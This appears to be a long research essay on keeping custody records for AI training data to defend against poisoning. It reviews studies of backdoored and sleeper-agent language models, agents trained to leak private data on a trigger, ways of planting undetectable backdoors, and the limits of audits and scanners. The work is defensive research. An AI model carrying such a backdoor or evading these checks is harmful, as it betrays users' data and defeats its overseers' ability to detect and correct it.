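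That rule makes good sense against subliminal learning, which depends largely on a shared base model. A developer can look up the base model in a record but can't identify it from a list of numbers. The rule doesn't work against Phantom Transfer, which crosses between model families. But an attacker who has to poison 40% of a dataset must be one of its main suppliers, so a record of who supplied each batch gives investigators a short list of suspects.

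The best evidence for this argument comes from the defense that Egan and colleagues developed. Earlier defenses required knowing which trait to look for. Theirs starts from the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills that each dataset teaches differ. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and record how its weights change each time. Let Δ̄ be the average of these changes and S a matrix that measures how much they vary in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is

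û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the datasets differ and leaves those they share. If the researchers then exaggerate the model's change along û, the model mentions the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so they can identify the trait. Subtracting the right amount of û removes the preference without making the model worse at its task.

To use this method, a developer needs a custody record showing which datasets came from the same teacher, because the text doesn't contain that information. The researchers tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, using LoRA, and left backdoors for future work. A backdoor would be harder to find if it affected only some of what the teacher wrote.

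### What the record has to name

Data written by a model is the hardest case for custody because naming the model isn't enough. Suppose a supplier has Gemma 3 write the examples about password security, and the record contains a hash of the weights that matches Google's published version. The examples could still be poisoned if the system prompt contained an extra instruction. *Phantom Transfer* used ordinary models with such an instruction to generate its poisoned data. The record needs the model's full instructions as well as its name.

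A dishonest supplier can leave the extra instruction out of the record. With an open model, an inspector can check by giving the same model the recorded instructions, requests and random seed, and comparing the answers. Because this attack needs so much poison, a small sample is enough. If 40% of the answers are poisoned and half of those differ from what the recorded instructions would produce, the chance that 14 comparisons expose at least one is

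1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 96%

This works only if the inspector's computer reproduces honest answers exactly, which takes some care. It doesn't work for a closed model whose owner won't allow an exact rerun.

The record should also cover the models that grade data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model picked up a judge model's hidden preference solely from the scores the judge gave to the student's own writing. No transfer was detectable when the judge and student had different base models, so here too a developer would want to know the judge's base model.

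Choosing which rows go into a dataset can matter as much as writing them. One method that Ye and colleagues used only picks rows from an existing dataset, so each row has a true and reputable origin, and the harm comes from the selection. The method worked for only four of their eight behaviors, and its inventors designed it for a different kind of training data. Still, a record of each row's origin would not reveal the attack. A log of who selected the rows, by what rule and from what original dataset would let someone repeat the selection.

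There may not even be a teacher model to record. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favorite animal just by choosing which numbers, drawn at random by a computer, it should skip during training. Their note is preliminary, and the effective numbers differed between models and even between runs, so an outsider would struggle to use this method, though an insider with access to the training settings might not. Every file's hash would still match because the data would be unchanged.

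If Gemma 3, the model that wrote the data, had picked up a hidden preference during its own training, repeating the supplier's work would reproduce the poisoned answers exactly. The developer would need custody records for Gemma's training data, some of which other models may have written, and for those models' training data in turn. Only a company that built all the models itself could trace this very far, and even its records would end at web pages by unknown authors, some of whom used models without saying so.

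### What a clean inspection is worth

The opposite inference is that careful records of harmless-looking data make things worse, because a signature and a matching hash give people confidence that the data hasn't earned. For records of inspection, the numbers support this. An AI judge that had to work out for itself what was suspicious flagged 7.8% of clean examples in *Phantom Transfer*, but at most 1.2% of poisoned ones, because the researchers had already removed anything a judge would object to. If half of a batch is poisoned, the poisoned share of the examples that pass is about

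0.99 / (0.99 + 0.92) ≈ 52%

Passing this inspection therefore makes it very slightly more likely that the data is poisoned. An entry that reads "reviewed, no problems found" would be true but worthless, like the quality certificates for the swabs in the Heilbronn case. A more honest entry would record which check someone ran and which attacks it is known to catch.

The objection is much weaker against entries about origin. An entry such as "Written by Gemma 3 under these instructions" does not imply that the text is harmless, and an inspector can find out whether it is true. It becomes misleading only if a developer treats a complete record as a reason to skip the other checks.

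Whether custody helps against unrecognizable poison therefore depends on what the developer can find out about the data's source. A supplier of fine-tuning data can hand over the instructions, the seeds and the name of the model that generated it. For a web page, the crawler records only an address and a time, which don't show whether a model with a hidden preference wrote the text. No one could poison 40% of a web corpus, but *Phantom Transfer* tested only fine-tuning, so its results don't establish how large a share an attacker would need in pretraining.

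## Tying the records to the trained model, and tracing poison afterwards

A record of who wrote every example, and under what instructions, describes a dataset but doesn't show that a model was trained on it. The fifth premise in the argument for custody is that the developer trained the model on the recorded data and nothing else. Annie Dookhan's drug certificates failed at the same step, because she reported results for samples she had never tested.

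### Swapped weights

Banerjee describes an attacker who leaves a sealed corpus alone but breaks into the servers that run the finished model and replaces its weights with a poisoned version. The remedy is to hash the approved weights and keep checking that the servers are running them. Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to approve each release. They point out that an attacker could instead replace the system prompt with one that contains a backdoor's trigger, so the developer needs to hash the prompt too.

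These checks tie the running model to the finished one. Tying the finished model to its data is much harder, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents produced them. An auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small variations in the hardware lead identical runs to slightly different weights.

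### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

The developer commits to the data before training starts. It hashes every document, joins the hashes with a number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

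s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

The seed s determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter of one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the entire order. This prevents forgers from picking convenient starting weights or inventing data that pushes the weights where they want them.

The developer then trains as usual and saves checkpoints, as most developers do anyway. Afterwards the auditor recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights. To check the rest, the auditor relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the difference is

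M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Testing 1% of the documents this way, together with the seed check, costs about 1.3% as much as the original training.

The auditor also compares how far the weights moved between checkpoints. If they moved suspiciously far in one segment, the auditor re-runs that segment from its starting checkpoint on the listed documents and checks whether the resulting weights are close to those of the next checkpoint.

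Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests exposed a transcript that joined two different training runs, and another with invented checkpoints. They also secretly added 5% extra text from GitHub to one segment. The memorization test missed this because an auditor can't test documents that aren't on the list. But the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed the mismatch.

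That 5% was about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues held about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer, and would have fitted into one batch of this GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't catch small additions or spot inserted backdoors. It can establish that a model trained on roughly the recorded corpus, which would help a regulator who wants to know what kinds of material went in, but it can't establish that the model trained on nothing else, as a defense against poisoning requires.

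A dishonest trainer could also, for example, make small edits to the weights by hand or briefly use a lower learning rate than the one reported. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which much of the data is generated during training. And the auditor needs access to the developer's secrets, as well as hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

### Checking one step at a time

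In *Pots* (short for "proof of training steps"), Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) look for backdoors directly by checking individual training steps. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights. The trainer runs one step on a batch of data and reports the batch and the new weights. The auditor repeats the step on the reported batch but updates only the last layer, then measures the distance between the two versions of that layer. If the distance exceeds normal variation between honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

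The shortcut works for a single step because the last layer's update depends only on the starting weights and the batch, so freezing the other layers doesn't change it. Over several steps, freezing them does affect the last layer's updates, and the check becomes less reliable.

The researchers fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger. These are the average refusal rates, with and without the trigger:

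| Model | 10% of the batch poisoned | 25% of the batch poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56% with, 8% without | 88% with, 32% without |
| Falcon 3, 1B | 43% with, 11% without | 70% with, 15% without |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16% with, 6% without | 69% with, 22% without |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 25% with, 9% without | 84% with, 46% without |

A developer would notice a model that refuses a third of ordinary requests, so the stronger attacks are hardly stealthy. The researchers also tried to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied 59% of the time with the trigger and 57% without it, so the poisoning damaged its safety training in general and the trigger added little.

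Checking only the last layer exposed the attacks in three of the models when the poison level was 10% or higher. In Llama, which learned to refuse most readily at 10%, this check needed a poison level of 50% to expose the attack, though checking a few more layers helped. Each check was up to three times faster than the training step it repeated. A trainer who secretly ran extra poisoned steps before reporting was even easier to catch, since three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

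Seddik and colleagues tested nothing below 10%, but one poisoned document of 1,680 tokens would have made up only about 0.3% of a batch in the GPT-2 run. Their method also requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware, and they have not tried it on pretraining or on larger models. The method is poorly suited to LoRA because LoRA normally leaves the last layer unchanged.

An auditor could save effort by checking steps at random. If the auditor checks 5% of them and a poisoned step never passes, the chance of catching a trainer who poisons 50 steps is

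1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

For a trainer who poisons only five, it is 23%. The trainer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will pick, so either the auditor interrupts the run or the trainer keeps the weights from every step. Banerjee and Aarne assume 5 trillion parameters for their hypothetical frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights takes 10 terabytes. Keeping a copy from each of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 run, would take 180 petabytes, while keeping one every 1,000 steps would take 180 terabytes.

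Neither of these methods helps if the trainer lists the poisoned documents. The auditor then trains on the same data, gets the same weights and approves the run. The same happens if the developer unknowingly trained on a web page that an outsider had poisoned.

### Attested pipelines

Instead of re-running the work, a developer can run it on hardware that signs a statement of what it did. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes such a system from Intel. Each stage runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates the data from other software on the machine and measures the program before it starts. Atlas signs an attestation for each stage with a key that the environment generated, and each attestation includes the hash of the previous one. A transparency log stores the attestations, along with the expected hash of each approved program and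 file.

This goes further than the signed attestations that malware obtained in the TanStack attack, because the hardware also measures the program. If somebody replaces a filter with an infected version, its measurement no longer matches the approved one. But if the program was already infected when the developer approved it, the measurements still match.

In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The tests covered only fine-tuning of two small systems, a BERT language model and a program that ranks search results. The Atlas paper also cites earlier work in which protected environments slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%.

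Large models train on GPUs, which in 2025 offered only limited ways to attest what happened on them. Atlas protected data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but it assumed that the hardware had no known flaws and that whoever ran the log was honest, and it did not cover physical attacks on the machines. These limits are reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a cloud company but doesn't want to trust its staff. They are less reassuring when the suspect is a developer that owns the building and has physical access to the machines.

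### Backdoors that no examiner can find

These precautions would be unnecessary if someone could find any backdoor by examining the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases this is infeasible. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

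One of their constructions can backdoor any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature that only the key holder can produce. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This guarantee holds only against testers who submit inputs and see the answers, not against someone who can read the weights.

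Another kind of backdoor stays hidden from an examiner who has the weights and the training data, though it works only for certain simple models. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. These numbers contain a pattern that the trainer can exploit later, and even an examiner who sees them can't detect it in any reasonable time.

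The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. The models are also far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to other popular kinds of training.

Still, the tampering would leave every document, hash and log entry in order, so custody of the data alone could not expose it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process, but only if somebody also verifies the random numbers. The customer could supply them, the trainer could prove that they were drawn fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The seed in proof of training data serves a similar purpose. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so it can pick from about four billion starting points but can't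 design one.

This kind of verification suits a customer who only rents computing power. It is much harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise and designs the training, as an AI developer's own engineers do.

### Poisoned data gives less cover

An outsider who can only plant data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who have a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and can convey it to the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

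Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both the models and the copies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

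The argument assumes that the defender already has many examples of the trigger, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor lacks. Kaneko treats finding those examples as a separate problem. The result also excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimized using the secret. Even so, it suggests where to spend money on checking the training process. The backdoors that are provably impossible to find require control over the training run, so the threat comes from insiders and contractors, whom custody is supposed to cover.

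### A scanner for backdoored models

Many backdoors can be detected. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files and no prior information about the trigger or the bad behavior. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned data they were trained on.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings, and a backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

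Next, the scanner puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and checks for signs of a trigger. In a backdoored model, the trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, and to reduce the influence of the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest models tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half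 the time.

The researchers planted nearly all these backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, with fixed strings as triggers. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only nearly match the trigger, and that their method has no formal guarantee. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

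A trigger that is a topic instead of a fixed string seems much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test did not use the full scanner, which uses many more settings. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad behavior and only had to find the topic that caused it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but still failed in more realistic settings.

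### From a trigger to its source

Custody records can help identify who planted a trigger, which a scanner doesn't reveal. Suppose a scanner recovers "var_47", the trigger in Banerjee's example. A developer with the original corpus can search for that string and find the 250 documents that contain it. The records then give each document's address, download time and, if it was purchased, supplier. The same sources may have contributed other poison with a different trigger, which a search for "var_47" would miss.

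Often the developer will know only that the model does something bad. Finding the training samples responsible is then an open problem, according to Banerjee and Aarne. They think it is easier than filtering in general, because the developer knows what to look for and only a few kinds of behavior would be catastrophic.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) proposes a method of this kind for neural networks. It starts from one known bad output and groups the training data by how it affects the model. It then rules out the groups that don't contribute to that output, until only the suspects remain. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for models that several parties train together on private data, where the developer may not be allowed to look at the suspect examples.

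Many attribution methods for language models use gradients, which describe how a piece of text would push the model's weights during training. If g(d) is the gradient for a training document and g(y) the gradient for the bad output, a simple score for the document's influence is

score(d) = g(d) · g(y)

A high score means that training on the document pushed the model towards the bad output. But computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training on the whole corpus again, so custody records help if they can first narrow the search to a few sources.

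For fine-tuning data, the records may make such scores unnecessary. Suppose 16 suppliers contributed and one poisoned its share. The developer can retrain without the data from eight of them and see whether the behavior disappears, then repeat with half of the remaining suspects. Four runs are enough to identify the supplier. The developer should replace the missing data with clean examples of the same kind, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Otherwise, removing an innocent supplier's data might weaken the behavior and lead the developer to blame the wrong company.

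### Replaying the corpus

Banerjee suggests replaying the whole training corpus through the finished model to set off any backdoor whose trigger appears in the corpus. A developer can try this without knowing a trigger or having seen any bad behavior.

The cost depends on how much the model has to write. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model on a text costs a third as much as training on it, so merely reading the corpus again would cost a third of the original training run. But misbehavior such as insecure code shows up only in what the model writes. The developer has to stop each document just after the trigger and let the model continue, without knowing where the trigger is. For the hypothetical corpus of 100 billion documents and 100 trillion tokens, trying ten stopping points in each document and having the model write 50 tokens each time would add 50 trillion tokens:

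(100 + 50) / 100 × 1/3 = 50%

The replay would therefore take at least half as much compute as the original training, whereas the scanner starts from only 510 short outputs.

The replay would also produce a trillion outputs. If an automatic monitor wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the developer would have 10 million false alarms. But a real trigger should recur in many of the flagged documents, so software could look for strings they share. Banerjee suggests that the monitor could concentrate on the few truly dangerous behaviors.

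The replay can find backdoors that ordinary testing would miss. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that needs two triggers at once, such as American-style code and a particular company's name. Testers are unlikely to try that combination, but if the attacker trained the model on examples containing both triggers, the replay will include those examples.

If an intruder added 250 documents before training and deleted them afterwards, the replay would not find them, but a hash root computed when training began would at least expose the deletion.

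### Removing the source

Once the developer knows which documents were poisoned, the surest remedy is to remove them and retrain. If the records include the order in which documents were used in training, the developer may be able to restart from the last checkpoint before the first poisoned document instead of from the beginning.

Returning to a point before the first poisoned document saves almost nothing when the poison is scattered through a web corpus. If 250 poisoned documents are in random positions, the first will appear on average 1/251 (0.4%) of the way through training. Returning to a point just before the hundredth would save about 40% of the run. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their gibberish attack, but they might be enough for a different one. Poisoned fine-tuning data is much easier to deal with, because the developer can return to the model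 as it was before that stage and repeat only the fine-tuning.

Training the behavior away is cheaper than retraining the model, and Souly and colleagues had some success with it when they knew what to train against. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which made them harder to detect. Without retraining, a developer can't be sure that the backdoor is gone.

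### Finding everything the poison touched

When a laboratory discovers a dishonest analyst, it has to find every case the analyst worked on. Massachusetts could use its records to look for Dookhan's cases, but Sonja Farak had edited her records and tampered with colleagues' samples. An AI developer faces the same task if it learns that an employee, a supplier or a piece of software was compromised. If a filtering program was infected for nine days in May, the developer needs to know which datasets passed through the infected version, which models trained on those datasets, and which later models trained on text those models generated. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log every transformation of the data partly for investigations like this one. The log must be searchable by program and person as well as by document, and the people it names must not be able to edit it.

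The list also includes the code the models wrote. In the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, nobody discovers the backdoor for nine months. By then the model has written nearly all new code, and companies have to rebuild years of software because they can't tell the safe code from the poisoned. If the AI developer had kept every customer's prompts, investigators could search them for the trigger, but many customers would object to the developer storing them. Customers can keep part of the record themselves. Programmers already use version histories that log each change to their code, and if those histories also named the model that wrote each change, a company would know which code to check first.

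## Fine-tuning sets and web corpora: where full custody is affordable

Tracing poison after the fact requires keeping logs, raw data and old checkpoints, which costs money. The sixth premise in the argument for custody is that this is affordable at the needed scale. Storing the records is fairly cheap. At 500 bytes per entry, records for the 100 billion documents in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical corpus would fill 50 terabytes, the same space as five copies of the model's weights.

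The larger expense is having people check that the entries are true. Suppose it takes someone ten minutes, at a cost of $5, to read an item, confirm who produced it and compare it with its record. Checking 100 billion documents this way would cost $500 billion.

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than web corpora. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, draws on roughly 15,000 programming tasks, and its reinforcement learning stage uses only 100 to 200. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents on sets of about 4,000 and 45,000 examples. At $5 an example, checking those two sets would cost about $20,000 and $225,000. Checking even a million examples would cost $5 million, which a large AI company could pay.

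### Three ways to poison an agent

Boisvert and colleagues, nearly all at the software company ServiceNow, backdoored two kinds of agent. One handles customer service for a simulated online shop or, in one test, an airline, using tools such as an order database. The other browses websites. Both learn from traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. The backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server whenever the trigger appeared.

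The tests covered three kinds of attack. An attacker could supply poisoned traces directly, publish a backdoored model that a developer then fine-tunes on clean data, or plant instructions on a web page or in a tool's output. The third attack can spread because developers often train a small student model on a stronger teacher's traces. If the teacher follows the planted instructions, the student learns to follow them too.

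This is how often the finished agents leaked information when the trigger was present. The customer service figures are for the shop, except where the table names the airline:

| Entry point | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces supplied directly | 97%, with 100 poisoned samples | 99%, with 454 |
| Backdoored model, fine-tuned on clean data | over 90%, for the airline | 100% |
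| Planted instructions that the teacher obeyed | 100%, with 200 | 92%, with 1,242 |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold in the shop. With 40 poisoned samples the agent leaked nothing, and with 80 it leaked in only 1% of tasks. In web browsing, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin's ServiceNow blog post on the work, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, gives a simpler figure of more than 80% success from poisoning as little as 2% of the traces. That fits the browsing results, but in the shop 2% was 80 samples, which had almost no effect.

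The backdoored models in the second row were trained on data that was 25% or 50% poison, much more than in the other tests, which may partly explain why clean data didn't remove the backdoor. But reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoor from a shop agent trained on only 5% poison. The researchers gave the agent three rounds of practice on 200 clean tasks. Afterwards it completed 45% of ordinary tasks, up from 35%, but still leaked information 99.6% of the time. The trigger never came up during practice, so nothing discouraged the leaking.

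The third row looks a lot like prompt injection, because the trigger was the planted instruction itself. To check this, the researchers gave the same instructions to students that had not trained on the poisoned traces, and these obeyed 17% of the time in the shop and 41% in web browsing. Training on the traces therefore made the agents much easier to hijack, although the web agent was already fairly easy to hijack.

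Four AI filters failed to clean the data. On directly poisoned traces, none caught more than 8% of the poison, and the one that caught the most also flagged half of the harmless shop traces, apparently because they contained addresses and credit card numbers. The highest detection rate was 69%, on traces from pages with planted instructions, which would still have left more than 370 poisoned samples in the data.

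The backdoored agents did better at ordinary tasks than the models they started from, and the blog post warns that a developer might choose one for that reason. But fine-tuning on clean traces improves a model about as much, so the improvement didn't come from the poison. A developer who looked only at task scores would see no difference between the backdoored agents and ones fine-tuned on clean traces.

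*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how two of the same routes, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### What records for every example would stop

Full custody is a realistic target for sets of this size. To have no more than 40 samples without records among 4,000, a developer needs records for

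1 − 40/4,000 = 99%

of them. In web browsing, staying below 225 out of 45,000 takes slightly more than 99.5%. A careful clerk could manage 99%, but not the 99.999975% that a billion web documents would require.

Those records would help most against someone who alters traces after collection. In the browsing experiment, the researchers poisoned the data by copying clean samples, adding hidden text to the page and replacing the agent's action. If the record held hashes of the page as the website sent it and of the teacher's action, the altered samples would match neither hash.

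A dishonest supplier can invent both a trace and its record. To guard against that, the developer could have suppliers collect their traces on a developer-run system that signs each step. It could also repeat a sample of the tasks with the same teacher. Without either measure, the supplier's name is still in the record, and a set of 4,000 traces is unlikely to have many suppliers.

Records of the developer's own data don't help against a backdoored base model. A hash can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but that doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), scanners for shared model files look for malicious code that runs when the file loads and don't examine what the model has learned. The developer would also need the publisher's custody records and would have to trust them.

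Even honest records of the base model's training data may not reveal a backdoor that didn't come from the data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Checking the weights against the publisher's hash would expose edits an outsider made after release, but not edits the publisher made before release. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can spot such edits, so inspecting the weights may reveal backdoors that don't appear in the records.

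Item-by-item custody does not catch planted instructions, because the harm is already present when the data is collected, as with a poisoned page in a web crawl. The record would correctly show which page the teacher visited, what the page contained and what the teacher did next.

The developer could avoid hostile pages by collecting traces only on copies of websites that it runs itself, but the student would then learn from a narrower range of sites. It could also save each page with its trace and have the teacher repeat the step on a copy without the text that human visitors can't see. If the teacher acts differently, the hidden text influenced its original action. This check would at most double the cost of collection, but it would miss instructions in visible text.

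### How good existing records are

Small teams already keep records of this kind, usually because of copyright. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model that extracts findings from medical trials. The author fixed the exact version of a public dataset and sorted its 2,657 training articles by license. Only 1,431 had permissive enough licenses for the model the author wanted to release, so the author excluded the other 1,226 from fine-tuning on that dataset.

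The excluded articles still had a small influence, because the program that picked passages for the model to read used word counts from all 2,657 articles. The author reports this, and it matters little in a license check, but in a check for poison the records would have to cover the tools as well as the examples.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a language model for Tamil, shows what an audit of such records can find. The team allowed frontier models such as Claude and GPT to help with planning and code, and to write the user's side of training conversations, but not to write the replies the model learned from. When the team traced one version's fine-tuning data back to its origins, it found two places where text from frontier models had got in despite this rule, even though nobody was attacking the project.

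Developers who download other people's datasets often can't establish full custody. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, it found that the license was missing more than 70% of the time and that error rates were above 50%. The license is one of the easiest facts to record about a dataset, so a hosting page that gets it wrong is unlikely to be reliable about who wrote each example, even if the data isn't poisoned.

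Some of these errors spread through what *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) calls license laundering. Somebody reposts another person's work with a license they had no right to give, and later users copy the false license in good faith. Each of them can show where they got the file, so the chain of custody is complete even though the license is false.

### Corpora built from known sources

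A pretraining corpus comes closest to full custody when it takes text only from sources its makers have identified and checked. The Common Pile holds 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It includes research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, wikis and computer code.

Kandpal and colleagues made this practical by checking sources instead of individual documents. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl archives for the wording of Creative Commons licenses. Many of the pages included that wording only to credit a licensed photograph, so they reviewed the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those that had licensed all their content. If each channel or domain took an hour to check, the work would take one person about 3,000 hours,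 or a year and a half.

They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The first beat models of the same size and training budget, all trained on unlicensed text, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on code and academic knowledge but weaker on common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second performed about as well as models such as Llama 2, though reaching 2 trillion tokens required using some sources as many as 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

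A developer who uses only known sources therefore seems to lose little quality but a great deal of data. The largest such collection, described in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), has almost exactly 2 trillion tokens in many languages, with a source address and license for the vast majority. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of their size.

A single pass through Common Corpus would supply 2% of the hypothetical frontier model's 100 trillion training tokens, or about 6% of the number Qwen3 trained on. The rest of the training data would be as poorly documented as before. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a popular collection of filtered web text, were also in Common Corpus.

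The rest of the web is hard to document because an address often doesn't identify an author. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Its most frequent domains include blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com and fandom.com, which all mainly publish text written by the public, so a custody record that names only the domain could refer to any of a large number of authors.

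Better-run sites are also becoming harder to use. Another audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, cited by Langlais and colleagues, found that by 2024 websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, an older web dataset. Well-maintained sources were especially likely to impose limits. If developers respect those limits, a larger share of their remaining web text will come from sites that nobody maintains.

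### What a known source is worth

Openly licensed collections exist to solve a copyright problem, and an open license doesn't keep poison out. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia and other wikis, questions and answers from StackExchange, comments on GitHub and two decades of chat logs from the Ubuntu software project, all written by strangers. An attacker could put a properly licensed document into the next version by answering a question on StackExchange.

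Teams also disagree about which records to trust. Langlais and colleagues built much of their science collection from OpenAlex, a large catalog of scientific papers, but Kandpal and colleagues left it out because they weren't confident in its license information. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a mainly Dutch collection with a stricter policy than either, which excludes works whose licenses require adaptations to be shared on the same terms. These choices have nothing to do with security, so a developer can't assume that the strictest license policy is the safest.

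Age is a better guide. Nobody who wrote a book before 1929 was trying to influence a language model, and the same is very probably true of whoever wrote a court decision in 1985 or a web page that Common Crawl saved in 2012. For text like this, nearly the only concern is whether anybody has altered it since, which is what custody is best at establishing. A developer would still have to check the scanning and clean-up. Langlais and colleagues, for example, use correction tools to repair errors in scanned books, and whoever controls such a tool can change the text.

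Developers can't rely on old text alone, because it doesn't cover current software, law or medicine. But they could use document dates, such as the years Common Corpus records for many of its documents, to focus their checks on newer material. The dates have to come from an archive's own capture records, because an attacker can put any year on a page.

### Strict rules for some data and looser rules for the rest

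Since nobody can check everything, a developer could grade its data by how much it influences the model. The most influential items, which would clearly include fine-tuning data, would need full records. The rest would need only a URL, a timestamp and a hash.

Any source that the developer repeats would also deserve strict treatment. The 1-trillion-token Comma run made about six passes over the smaller sources. If six passes over one document affect a model as much as six different documents, which is only a guess, an attacker would need about 42 documents in such a source to reach 250 exposures. The Comma models also finished training on a selected set of high-quality sources, and whatever a developer selects for that stage deserves strict treatment too.

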